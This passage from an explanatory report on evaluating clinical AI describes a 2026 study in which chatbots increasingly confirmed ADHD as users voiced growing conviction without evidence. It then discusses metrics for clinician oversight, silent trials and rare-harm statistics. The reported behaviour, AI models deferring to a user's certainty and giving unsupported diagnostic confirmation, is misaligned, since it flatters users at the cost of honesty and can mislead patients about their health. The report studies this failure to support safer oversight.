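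Users can also persuade a model to give a diagnosis. For *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios about adults who suspect they have ADHD, each told in five messages. Every scenario had two versions with the same first message. In one, the later messages added clinical evidence, such as whether the problems had begun in childhood. In the other, the user added no such evidence but reported a positive online screening test, recognised themselves in posts about ADHD, grew more certain and finally asked the model to confirm the diagnosis.

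The researchers tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in July and August 2026. They counted a response as a failure if it expressed more diagnostic certainty than the information supported.

| Share of responses that failed | Message 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence added | 9.0% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Only conviction added | 9.7% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 29.2% | 38.2% | 22.2% |

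The two overall figures, 9.6% and 22.2%, come from different conversations. The rise within a conversation was steeper, from 9.7% to 38.2%, and most of it came before the user asked for confirmation. With growing conviction, the failure rate ranged from 15.0% for ChatGPT to 30.8% for Doubao.

A positive screening result is weak evidence of ADHD. Qin and colleagues cite primary care data in which only 12% to 22% of people who screened positive on a common questionnaire had the condition. A clinician would ask about childhood and other possible causes, such as poor sleep. The models generally used this information well when the messages included it, so their main failing was accepting the user's certainty as a substitute.

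The size of the effect is less certain. By the fifth message, the conviction version mentioned ADHD about six times and the evidence version about once, so repetition alone may have influenced the models. The raters' findings at the fifth message are also hard to reconcile, because they found that a third of responses confirmed ADHD without support but that 83% handled the request for confirmation appropriately. The patients were invented, so the study can't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

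The steering experiments showed the same weakness when clinicians gave their opinions. A clinician can check the model's reply against the patient, but someone asking about their own symptoms may have nothing to check it against.

### What to measure before changing the level of review

A hospital that wants to reduce review needs to know which errors its clinicians are catching. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend tracking how often clinicians override the system and whether its performance changes over time or differs between groups of patients. The table adds two measures that matter for choosing tests.

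| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed serious disease | Patients with a serious disease that the system missed, divided by all patients who had one | Another hospital may make the diagnosis, and the first never hears of it |
| Yield per test | Recommended tests that changed the diagnosis or treatment, divided by all recommended tests done | A very high yield may mean too few tests |
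| Overrides later judged right | Overrides that reviewers considered correct, divided by all overrides reviewed | It leaves out bad advice that clinicians accepted |
| Results by patient group | Each measure above, by age, sex, language and so on | Small groups give unstable figures |
| Performance after an update | The same cases run through the old and new versions | The average can stay level while new errors replace old ones |

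Suppose clinicians override 5% of recommendations and reviewers judge one in ten of those overrides right. In every 1,000 recommendations, the clinicians then correct 5 and reject 45 that were sound. The hospital could consider reducing clinician oversight for that task if the 5 errors were trivial, but not if one of them would have killed somebody. If reviewers instead judged six in ten overrides right, clinicians would be correcting 30 recommendations in every 1,000, and reducing their oversight would be hard to defend.

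A low override rate can also mean that clinicians have stopped reading the recommendations. Hospitals can check for this by planting errors in simulated cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, and counting how many the clinicians notice.

Averages can hide harm to a small group. If the system makes a serious error for 1% of the 9,500 patients who don't need an interpreter and 4% of the 500 who do, the overall rate is 1.15%. That looks acceptable, although patients who need an interpreter are four times as likely to suffer a serious error. The hospital could keep full review for them and reduce it for the others.

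### Silent trials

In a silent trial, software runs on real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them can't see its answers. The hospital records each answer before the outcome is known and later compares it with what happened. The software's mistakes can't affect care, and it has to work with the incomplete and badly organised records it would be given in normal use. A silent trial is also a good way to test an updated model while the old version stays in service.

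A silent trial works less well for test recommendations. If the model recommends a scan that the doctor didn't order, there is no result to show whether the scan would have helped. Reviewers have to judge whether it would have, or follow the patient long enough to see whether a disease appears. A silent trial also can't measure how clinicians would respond to the advice. A system that interviews patients can't run silently at all, since the patient has to talk to it. The nearest equivalent is the AMIE clinic study, in which a supervisor watched the interview and the patient had an ordinary appointment afterwards.

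### Why rare harms need many patients

A short run without harm is weak evidence that rare harms won't occur. If a harm occurs at rate r, independently across patients, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. A system that seriously harms 1% of patients would therefore have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seriously harming none of 300 patients.

By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate consistent with no events is roughly 3 ÷ n.

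| Patients with no event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (the AMIE clinic study) | 3% |
| 250 (Utah's first phase, as agreed) | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,250 (Utah's first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These figures hold only if somebody would have noticed every event. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but a patient who becomes ill two months after a renewal may never connect the two or tell the company.

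Showing that a system rarely misses a disease takes even more patients, because only people with the disease can be missed. If one patient in 100 has a serious disease, a hospital needs about 30,000 patients to include 300 who have it. The system would have to detect all 300 to show that it misses fewer than 1% of cases. If it missed one, the hospital would need about 47,000 patients to show the same thing.

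Comparing the system with clinicians is harder still. A trial with the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level would need about 47,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. One hospital is unlikely to enrol that many, so hospitals would have to pool their results, which they could do only while they all used the same version of the model.

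A hospital needs much less evidence to narrow a model's autonomy than to widen it. One preventable death can reveal a fault that would harm the next similar patient, and the hospital can restore clinician review that day while it investigates. It should decide in advance which events would restore review and who has the authority to order it, because the clinicians who used to do the reviewing may have other work by then.
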